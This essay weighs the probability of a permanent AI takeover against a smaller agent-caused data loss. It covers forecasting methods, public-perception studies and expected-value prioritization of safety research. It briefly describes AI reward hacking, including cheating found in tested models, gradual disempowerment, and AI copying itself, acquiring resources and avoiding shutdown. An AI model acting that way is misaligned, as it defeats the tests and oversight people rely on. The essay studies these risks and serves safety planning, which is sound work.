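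Short-term accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risk, so a reader can't use these scores to choose between 3% and 0.38%. Karger had expected an unclear result because people who disagreed about extinction often made similar forecasts for the next few years. More questions will resolve in 2030.

Since then, most forecasters have again underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of developments and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less so. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18. Forecasters whose low estimate for C depends mainly on slow progress therefore have good reason to raise it, while those who expected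 fast progress and safe systems have much less reason to.

### Do specific forecasts do better?

Vague forecasts are hard to score, which makes it hard to check whether specific forecasts about technology have been more accurate. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, Philip Tetlock gives the example of "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who used the phrase to mean 20% scores 0.64, sixteen times the 0.04 scored by one who used it to mean 80%.

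This kind of vagueness can do damage. In 1961, American military chiefs reviewed a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and said it had a "fair chance" of success. David Gray, the general who led the review, had meant odds of about three to one against. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports that he later believed his imprecise language had contributed to the blunder.

The event can be vague too. "AI will transform medicine" could be true already or still false in 2060, depending on who is judging.

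In 2013, Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues checked old technology forecasts against events and recorded how much interpretation each one needed. Near-term forecasts did better than long-term ones, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. Forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often. This is only weak evidence that vagueness doesn't harm accuracy, because a judge who has to interpret a forecast can interpret it generously, and any such review has to leave out forecasts too vague to score.

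Long-range forecasts with clear outcomes have a mixed record. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Both subjects allow precise questions, so precision alone can't explain why expertise helped with only one.

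The evidence for precise probabilities is better. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes the psychologist Barbara Mellers on a study of geopolitical forecasts. Replacing forecasters' numbers with words, or with a scale that had too few categories, made the forecasts less accurate, and most of the lost information came from the best forecasters. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman said that precision helped especially with very rare events. Forecasters could eventually score their forecasts of these events, but the finding still suggests that the team shouldn't round every answer below 5% to "very unlikely".

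An event with a precise probability can also be unlikely. If a forecaster gives each of 20 detailed scenarios a 5% chance and one of them happens, the forecaster has done well even though the other 19 didn't happen.

### Setting a number for C

Some people would rather not give a number for an event like C, but their decisions about it would still depend on a guess at its probability. Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, thinks warnings about disasters that could bring down whole systems are worth many false alarms. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) argues that deciding how many false alarms to accept already requires a rough judgment of probability. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how much the methods of superforecasting improve such judgments for rare, extreme events. That is a good reason to treat the number as tentative.

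The safety team can start by asking its members to estimate C in two formats. Half answer in percentages and half in "1 in X", without examples, and a week later they swap. Suppose one member answers 2% the first time and 1 in 5,000 the second. Her answers differ by a factor of 100, and averaging them would hide that. She should work out what she was thinking each time. Perhaps 2% was the smallest percentage that seemed respectable, or perhaps she chose 5,000 only because it sounded big.

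She can then compare C with chances she understands. Coin tosses are useful because nobody has feelings about them and each extra head halves the chance. The chance of five heads in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3%. For ten in a row it is about 0.1%, and for twenty about one in a million. If she thinks C is less likely than five heads but more likely than ten, her estimate is between 0.1% and 3%. She should ask which event is more likely rather than which she would prefer to bet on, because winnings would be worth little to her after a permanent takeover.

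Known frequencies of disasters can help too, if they match the claim. Steinhardt's rate of roughly 2% a year, for events that killed at least 1% of the world's population, comes to about 38% over 24 years. This is neither an upper nor a lower bound for C, because a takeover might kill fewer people than that and most such events wouldn't take control from anyone. Current expert opinion is a closer comparison. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that its expert panel considered catastrophes killing more than 10% of humanity, which again overlaps with C but isn't the same event. The experts' answers may depend on format as much as anyone's, and so may Carlsmith's 5%, which he built from percentages.

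The member should record the range as well as a best guess. If a decision later requires a single number, the way she combines the two ends of the range matters. The geometric mean of 0.1% and 3% is about 0.5%, but if she thinks the two ends are equally likely to be right, the chance of C is their ordinary average, 1.55%, which depends mostly on the high end because the range is so wide. A team should likewise keep all its members' answers, because different ways of combining them can give very different results. If five people answer 1 in a million, 0.01%, 0.4%, 5% and 30%, their median is 0.4% and their average is about 7%.

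It should also keep the reasons, including what would change each person's mind. In the 2023 debate, the sceptics gave about a 1% chance that an independent tester would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They said that if this happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. With a note like that, colleagues can work out how the next test result should affect the estimate, which they couldn't do from "0.1%" alone.

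AI systems can now easily automate some of this. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard on which several AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week, each giving a short rationale and its main sources. Alexander says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well these systems do on other kinds. The team could ask such a system about C in both formats within minutes. If it answered 1% in one format and 1 in 100,000 in the other, its record on traditional questions such as elections would be little reason to trust either answer.

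## Comparing everyday AI harms with catastrophes

Nobody has shown that people systematically underrate or overrate the probability of abstract catastrophes compared with everyday harms. Much of the evidence cited on this question measures concern or priority rather than probability. Concern is how worried someone feels, priority is how much attention or money they think a problem should get compared with other problems, and probability is how likely they think the event is. Someone can give a permanent AI takeover a 2% chance, not worry about it, and still want governments to spend more on preventing it.

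### Headlines about extinction

The largest experiments on the subject tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three experiments during 2024. Participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, present problems such as biased decisions and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

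In the third and largest experiment, 4,800 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. They rated existential risks clearly lower than immediate ones on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact.

It was reasonable for participants to rate everyday AI harms as more likely than a catastrophe, and rating the two as equally likely would have been harder to justify. AI systems already make biased decisions and spread misinformation, so the chance that they will do so within ten years is close to 100%. Few people who worry about an AI catastrophe would put its probability anywhere near that high by 2034.

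The impact ratings look stranger, since human extinction would be worse than any amount of misinformation, but the scale stopped at 10. Someone who had already given job losses an 8 could rate extinction only two points higher, so the ratings can't measure how much worse people think extinction would be.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents were "much more worried about present risks". However, the three main questions were about capability, likelihood and impact rather than worry. A person can think biased hiring software is almost certain and still find it less frightening than an AI takeover.

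The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but had no consistent effect on views of immediate harms. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the third experiment it rose by 0.11, indistinguishable from no change. The rated likelihood of immediate harms rose slightly in both experiments, but not reliably.

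So catastrophe stories don't seem to reduce individual readers' concern about everyday harms, at least after five headlines. Years of coverage might have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the result doesn't show how such stories affect funding and regulators' attention, where one topic can displace another even if every reader cares about both.

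### When worry and probability disagree

People's worries often don't match the probabilities they give. In earlier work by the research group Rethink Priorities, the median American estimate for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Yet polling suggested that the public worried substantially less about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate. That is surprisingly little worry if people really believe the 15%, but they may not. The "1 in X" survey gives a strong reason to doubt that such percentages reflect what people believe.

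Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the warnings to their own lives. Both barriers could well reduce concern, but neither implies that people underestimate the probability of extinction.

How highly people prioritize a risk is just as loosely tied to how probable they think it is. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans about extinction from any cause. The median estimate of its probability was 5%, but the median probability respondents required before making it society's very highest priority was 30%. Yet 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority, while 71% set a threshold above their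 own estimate. At least a third must have contradicted themselves by giving both answers.

Another 251 Americans ranked extinction sixth of eight issues, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above transport and car crashes. Two experiments count against treating this low ranking as evidence that they thought extinction improbable. In the first, participants who had just considered a threat to a city of one million people lowered their threshold for extinction from a median of 20% to 9.5%, but their priorities barely changed (d = 0.07). In the second, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences lowered the median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%, again with no change in priorities. Because that estimate more than halved without changing priorities, the ranking is a poor guide to how probable people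 think extinction is.

Experts' top concerns can also differ from their severity ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts named their top three concerns, but twentieth when specialists rated severity. Differences in who answered may explain part of the gap, since experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could name any risk as a top concern.

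### Stories with one victim

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, by Tabi Ward and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether concrete stories about AI alarm people more than abstract ones. They gave 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia a short story about one AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Participants reported their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

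Both versions raised concern, but the one with a single victim raised it by 0.06 points more on the concern scale (p = 0.016). With two groups of roughly equal size, that p-value corresponds to a d of about 0.11, smaller than the average effect of vividness in earlier persuasion experiments. The effect is probably real, but its small size gives a team a little less reason to worry about being swayed by a victim's story.

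Ward and her colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. People rated the single-victim stories as more vivid (a caption in the post mistakenly reverses this), and vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 points. Their sense of control over the risk accounted for almost none. The remaining 0.02 points weren't statistically distinguishable from zero, so the researchers concluded that vividness fully explained the effect.

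That conclusion is too strong. The remaining part had a standard error of 0.03, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.08, a range that includes the whole effect. More seriously, the researchers randomly assigned the type of victim but not the vividness. Readers may have called a story vivid because it alarmed them, or sympathy for the victim may have raised both ratings.

One partial safeguard is to calculate how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain the result away. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that helps people write stories about their own lives under possible future policies. In its experiment on science funding, the estimated effect of feeling close to an issue on supporting action would vanish if an unmeasured factor created a correlation of about 0.4 between the two. A general tendency to give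 high ratings might create a correlation nearly that strong.

Even a perfect mediation analysis of Ward's data could explain only people's worry, not the probability of the harms. A commenter on the post warned that concern is a poor target unless people also come to understand something true, and the author acknowledged that the outcome was imprecise. Most of the stories were about everyday harms that had already happened, but the most compelling was an invented story, set in the future, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. This suggests that a harm can be gripping without having a precedent.

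Telling people that a threat is nearer, as opposed to describing it more vividly, seems to have little effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 Americans. Three groups were told that AI able to replace many kinds of worker would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth was given no date. The date people were given barely affected when they expected jobs to disappear. Only the 2060 group became significantly more worried about losing work, perhaps because they found the later date easier to believe.

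### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys in which people gave probabilities before and after hearing the case for catastrophe at length. At the event, held at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, who argues that AI is likely to bring ruin, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

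The question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 of them. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The rise in the median looks large mainly because the ranges were wide. Fifty-four of the 89 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

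| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, as we would expect if the evening taught them arguments the others already knew. They may also have been easier to persuade. The fall among the experts is based on two people.

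Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. This compares a hypothesis fitted to the actual split after the fact with the hypothesis that people were equally likely to move up or down, so the ratio is the largest possible for this data. It is strong evidence that answers went up, but it doesn't show why they did or whether the new answers are better.

The audience was far from typical. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question, though without the "unimpeded" assumption. Before the talk, 93% of the matched attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The sample was self-selected twice, since attendees chose to spend an evening on a book with that title and the matched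 group also chose to fill in both surveys.

Those outside surveys also can't replace a control group, which would have answered the same question twice with an unrelated talk in between. Some attendees may have felt they should sound more worried after hearing a worried speaker, who was also one of the study's two authors.

A rougher poll suggests why a control matters. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes asking Americans for the probability that advanced AI would lead to humanity's extinction or disempowerment, showing them one argument, and asking again. The median starting answer was 11%. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven "arguments" said only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. It was less effective than most at raising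 estimates, but people found it more compelling than most, and its overall results were similar to the others'. In an early round that listed counterarguments under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it.

The evidence that people underrate catastrophe is therefore mostly that they show little concern about it and give it low priority, which may have little to do with how probable they think it is. Two findings might suggest that people overrate it: median estimates run from 5% to 15%, far above the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100, and audiences raise their estimates after an hour with an advocate. But the medians depend on the format of the question, nobody knows whether the superforecasters are right, and an advocate can give good reasons. The evidence for either bias is too weak to justify correcting an estimate for it.

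### The experiment nobody has run

To settle the matter, researchers would have to describe the same AI risk abstractly to some people and concretely to others, then ask both groups how probable it is. No published study appears to have done this as of December 2026. Coleman and colleagues suggested comparing general and single-cause descriptions of extinction in future work.

Several recent studies come close to testing how concreteness affects judgments of probability. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues showed 960 Americans everyday uses of a fictional chatbot. Half read about a specific failure, such as a supposedly nut-free recipe that contained nuts, and rated how likely something similar was. The other half thought of a failure themselves and rated that. Because the two halves judged different events, comparing their ratings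 doesn't clearly show the effect of concreteness. Participants tended to rate physical harms as less likely than other kinds, which matches their rarity in published incidents.

Ashkinaze and colleagues compared personalised stories about cuts to science funding and attacks on satellites with fixed, expert-written stories on the same issues. The personalised stories made both issues feel closer by nearly the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations), but they raised support for action much more for satellites (0.54) than for science funding (0.16). Participants did not give probability estimates. A 14-month wait for a specialist helped some of them imagine the cuts but struck others as absurd, so concrete details can make a story less believable as well as more.

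The study whose measure matched most closely came from medicine. *The effect of narratives on perceived antibacterial resistance susceptibility* tested whether stories made Dutch medical students feel more at risk from resistant bacteria than plain risk information did. Neither reading a story nor writing one had that effect.

In a good experiment on C, everyone would judge C itself, by any route, and not just the route they had read about. They would do so after reading one of four texts:

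- the claim alone
- the claim with a plain account of one route
- the claim with the same facts told as a vivid story
- the claim with an equally vivid story about something irrelevant

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of learning about a route or being reminded of it, which may be a good reason to change an estimate. Comparing the second and third would show the effect of vividness, which is not a good reason to change one. The fourth group would show whether people tend to give higher numbers after reading something exciting. Half of each group should answer in percentages and half in the form "1 in X".

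Four more groups should do the same for E, because a bias against catastrophes in particular would change the answers for C more than those for E. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.1 between two groups requires about 1,570 people in each, or more than 12,500 across all eight. Comparing the effects on C and E would require even more. A sample of 12,500 is large for a psychology experiment, but not much larger than the combined sample of Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments.

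The stories changed people's estimates. To find out whether the stories also made those estimates more accurate, researchers could repeat the study with several dozen claims like E that can be checked within two years.

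## Turning the estimates into research priorities

Even a perfectly accurate probability wouldn't tell the safety team whether to work on E, a large data loss caused by an AI agent, or C, a permanent AI takeover by 2050. A likely harm may be too small to matter much, and a terrible one may be beyond anyone's power to prevent. A rough formula for the value of a piece of work is

value = probability × loss × share of the risk that the work removes.

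The last factor should cover only the difference the team itself makes. If another company would publish the same fix six months later, the team should count only the harm it prevents in those six months.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* divides the same quantity into scale, solvability and neglectedness. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the framework, writes these out as three ratios:

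- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the factors together gives the good done per extra person or dollar. One more researcher increases the effort on a problem by 10% if ten people already work on it, but by only 0.1% if a thousand do. 80,000 Hours expects later researchers to achieve less, because earlier ones take the best opportunities. *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight. A team can make this mistake by counting neglectedness twice. If its estimate of the share of the problem that its work would remove already allows for everyone else's work, it shouldn't add a bonus because the field is small.

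### E against C

Suppose the team gives E a 60% chance, calls the loss from E one unit, and thinks a year's work would remove 10% of the risk. That work is worth 60% × 1 × 10% = 0.06 units. For C, suppose the probability is between 0.5% and 5%, the loss is 10,000 units, and a year's work would remove 0.1% of the risk. That work is worth between 0.05 and 0.5 units.

All these numbers are invented. Under them, work on E is worth slightly more than work on C at the bottom of C's probability range, and work on C is worth about eight times as much as work on E at the top. The two are equal when C's probability is 0.6%. At the midpoint of the range, 2.75%, work on C is worth 0.275 units.

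The share removed matters just as much, and the team knows even less about it.

| Share of C that the work removes | Value if C has a 0.5% chance | Value if C has a 5% chance | Better choice, with E at 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.05 | E |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.5 | Depends on the probability |
| 1% | 0.5 | 5 | C |

E's value is uncertain too. If there is a 70% chance that the agent's supplier would soon make the same fix anyway, the team's work removes only 3% of the risk. The value of working on E then falls to 0.018, and C ranks first throughout the middle row.

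None of these numbers follows from how concrete the claims sound, but how someone defines a problem can bias the comparison. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one. Malaria, for example, looks better than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of global health. "Stop agents from deleting backups" has the same advantage over "prevent an AI takeover", so the team should also pick the most promising piece of work on C to make the comparison fair.

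Expert surveys give only limited help in estimating the share of a risk that work would remove. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5% for all 24 risks, and above 10% for five of them, including dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power, even if governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. A remaining risk of 12% could mean that these efforts had removed two fifths of a 20% risk or one fifth of a 15% risk. In either case, the reduction would come from everybody's efforts combined, and one team would contribute only a small part of it.

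### Are concrete problems easier to solve?

Concreteness is probably a better guide to tractability, meaning how much progress a given amount of effort would bring, than to probability. A researcher with a clear test of success can find out in weeks that an idea doesn't work and try another, while someone trying to "keep AI under human control" may work for years without learning whether anything has improved.

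Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, built a research programme around this advantage. They wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and illustrated five of them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision.
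- Scalable oversight: it has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, although people can't check every decision.
- Safe exploration: it tries out mopping methods and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it takes habits that were safe in an office onto a factory floor.

The paper set aside superintelligence scenarios on the grounds that they could lead to needlessly speculative discussions. It predicted that experiments on ordinary machine learning would help with both short-term and long-term risks.

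The discussion of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows how a concrete case can expose flaws that would be hard to find in a proposal as vague as "limit the robot's influence". One way to prevent a cleaning robot's side effects is to penalise it for any change to the room, but then it would also try to stop people from moving the furniture. Another is to limit its "empowerment", a measure of how much information its choices carry about what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the robot only one bit of empowerment, because it can only press the button or leave it alone.

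The programme produced useful methods. In 2017, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, helped train a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgments of which of two video clips looked better. Companies later used similar methods to train chatbots. This was progress on teaching AI systems what people want without writing it all down. But it is hard to say how much it reduced the probability of C, because it also made AI systems more useful and so encouraged companies to build more of them.

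The list remained influential. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still presents it, alongside a 2022 agenda by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that takes a wider view of safety, including monitoring and the setting in which people use a system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original problems with real cases to find difficulties that existing frameworks miss. The problems remain unsolved. A clear test made reward hacking easier to study, for example, but after ten years of work it still turns up in the cheating that UK AISI found in every model it tested.

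A survey of researchers also gives reason to doubt that concreteness and tractability go together. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of technical AI safety and security from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability, then multiplied the two averages. Eight areas came out as highly important but not tractable with an extra $10 million over two years. Several of these were very concrete, such as controlling who can access a system and securing its supply chain. The area with the highest combined score, how abilities emerge as models grow, is much more general.

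The ratings are rough, because only three people rated that top area's importance and only four rated its tractability. But Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which ranks importance and cost-effectiveness separately, also reports that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out. Many of these need governments or several companies to act together, so an engineer may know exactly what a secure data centre requires and still be unable to get one built.

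The survey's definitions also limit its use to the safety team. Its tractability question was about "significant, measurable advancements", which puts any area without an agreed measure at a disadvantage. Its importance question was whether solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of harm that killed more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion. Work that prevented an accident with 101 deaths and work that prevented C could both score 5. One area's importance score can be at most five times another's, so the ratings can't show that one loss is 10,000 times as large as another.

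### A risk that is hard to turn into an experiment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to C that is much harder to study than a cleaning robot. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, and that this reason disappears as AI replaces that work, even if no AI system plots to seize power. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

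They also argue that trying to repair one part of society can weaken another. If the government shares out AI profits to replace lost wages, people keep an income but become dependent on the government. Competition also discourages firms from limiting their use of AI, because a firm that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

The usual economic statistics might not reveal disempowerment, because people could grow richer while their influence shrank. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws, among other things. They leave open how to tell helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence, and where the point of no return might lie. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

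If nobody knows how to stop a danger, that is a good reason to give a low estimate of the share of the risk that a year's work would remove, but not to lower the estimate of its probability. If anything, such a danger is more likely to happen than an equally strong one with a known remedy.

Breaking the risk into steps can make it easier to study. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs and they can no longer afford basic necessities. Researchers could measure every step, but the pathway covers only the version of the risk in which people become poor. If people instead stayed comfortable but lost their influence, a researcher who tracked poverty because it was measurable would miss the harm.

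It is safer to test a single link in the argument while keeping the rest in mind. Kulveit and colleagues compare AI-funded governments with "rentier" states, which rely on income such as oil money instead of taxes. Historians could check whether governments became less responsive after such income replaced taxes and, where citizens regained influence, how they did so. This would test the link only in states run by human officials. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies another assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption, which researchers could test separately.

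### Choosing questions that bear on the big one

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed a more systematic way to find tests for an abstract risk. A conditional tree starts with an "ultimate question" and adds earlier events that would change a forecaster's answer to it. The Forecasting Research Institute team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned their suggestions into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the answer.

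One of these asks whether, by 2030, AI systems will take away basic freedoms from a substantial part of some country's population. This would include preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months.

The team judged how useful a question is by calculating its value of information, meaning how much the answer would be expected to change a forecaster's estimate for the ultimate question. For example, one superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance and the loss of freedoms a 0.5% chance, but would raise the chance of extinction to 10% if the loss of freedoms happened. For these estimates to be consistent, the chance of extinction must fall to about 0.05% if freedoms are not lost.

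The size of a change from an old estimate p to a new estimate q is

D = q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The rise to 10% gives 0.529 bits and the fall to 0.05% gives 0.00022 bits. Weighting each by its probability gives the value of information:

0.5% × 0.529 + 99.5% × 0.00022 ≈ 0.0029 bits.

Answering the question would give this forecaster about 25% of the 0.0114 bits they would gain from learning for certain whether AI would cause extinction.

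The eight superforecasters gave an average of 3.55%, the highest for any question about 2030. One forecaster's estimate accounts for most of that, since the other seven averaged only about 0.5%. The experts also ranked this question highest, with an average of 1.26%. With so few people, the team found no statistically significant differences between the questions in its main survey.

The calculation shows that some easily measured questions are of little use to forecasters. The question of whether AI systems would be buying over $1 million of goods and services a year on their own scored 0.02% among superforecasters, although the four experts who rated it found it more useful. On average, questions drawn from interviews and due to resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative to superforecasters as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

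The safety team would have to put C at the top of its own tree. The study's ultimate question was about extinction, which C doesn't require, so copying the tree unchanged would replace C with an easier question.

The team also needs to know whether an answer could change its decision. Suppose it gives C a 1% chance, which makes work on C worth 0.1 units, more than work on E. A test that would move the estimate to either 1.3% or 0.7% can't change the team's choice, because work on C would still be worth more in both cases. A test with a 20% chance of raising the estimate to 3% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.5% could lead the team to switch to E if the estimate falls. If the results don't affect other projects, only the second test is worth running.

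### How forecasters would divide the money

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered three questions about priorities, before and after the tournament. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that participants divided an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks.

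Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share in every case but one. On the $50 billion question after the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and put AI second.

Probability alone doesn't explain these answers. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and AI only 2.13%. They may have favoured AI because they thought it about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but that wouldn't explain why, of the three questions, AI's share was smallest when they had to imagine that nobody was spending anything. This pattern fits Hadshar's suggestion that they considered AI underfunded at the time.

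Their answers are a useful record of what informed people would do, but a poor substitute for the team's own calculation. The questions didn't cover what share of each risk the money would remove, and spending on AI safety has changed since 2022.

### Ways to get the correction wrong

Someone who has learned to distrust vivid stories may start giving extra credit to every abstract claim, which overrates C. With an unsupported fivefold bonus, work on C would be worth between 0.25 and 2.5 units, more than work on E throughout the range. Every other vague worry would get the same bonus, so the bonus wouldn't help the team choose among them.

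We can also overrate C when the potential loss is so large that it outweighs a made-up probability, however small. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a reward in return. However unlikely Pascal thinks the reward is, the mugger can promise one large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile.

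The team could do this to itself. If it counts all future generations, it might raise the loss from C to 10 billion units. Even if C had a one-in-a-million chance and the work removed only 0.001% of that risk, the work would be worth 0.1 units, more than work on E. But nobody can distinguish 0.001% from 0.00001%, and the smaller share would reduce the value to 0.001 units. An estimate of 0.5% to 5% for C is much too high to count as a mugging, but inventing a tiny figure for the share of risk removed can cause the same problem. 80,000 Hours first assumes that a proposed solution isn't very effective, and raises its estimate only as far as the evidence allows. This is a sensible defence, because a larger possible loss is not evidence that the work will succeed.

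Funding only measurable work, by contrast, underrates C. If every project has to show a measured reduction in harm within two years, work on gradual disempowerment will get almost no funding, however likely that risk is. The team can instead ask researchers, for example, what result would make them abandon their approach. Historians who study rentier states could say in advance which pattern would count against the theory, even though they can't measure how much their work reduces C.

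Treating a planning scenario as a forecast can make the estimate too high or too low, because people tend to overrate the route they have worked through and may forget the others. Two of the seven superforecasters who took part in a later round of the conditional trees study had raised their estimates of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues think the cause may have been events in the intervening months or thinking through the scenarios. If the team rehearses its response to an AI copying itself onto outside servers, the team may learn that nobody knows whom to phone at night. It should fix that, but the rehearsal gives it no reason to think this route is more likely than before.
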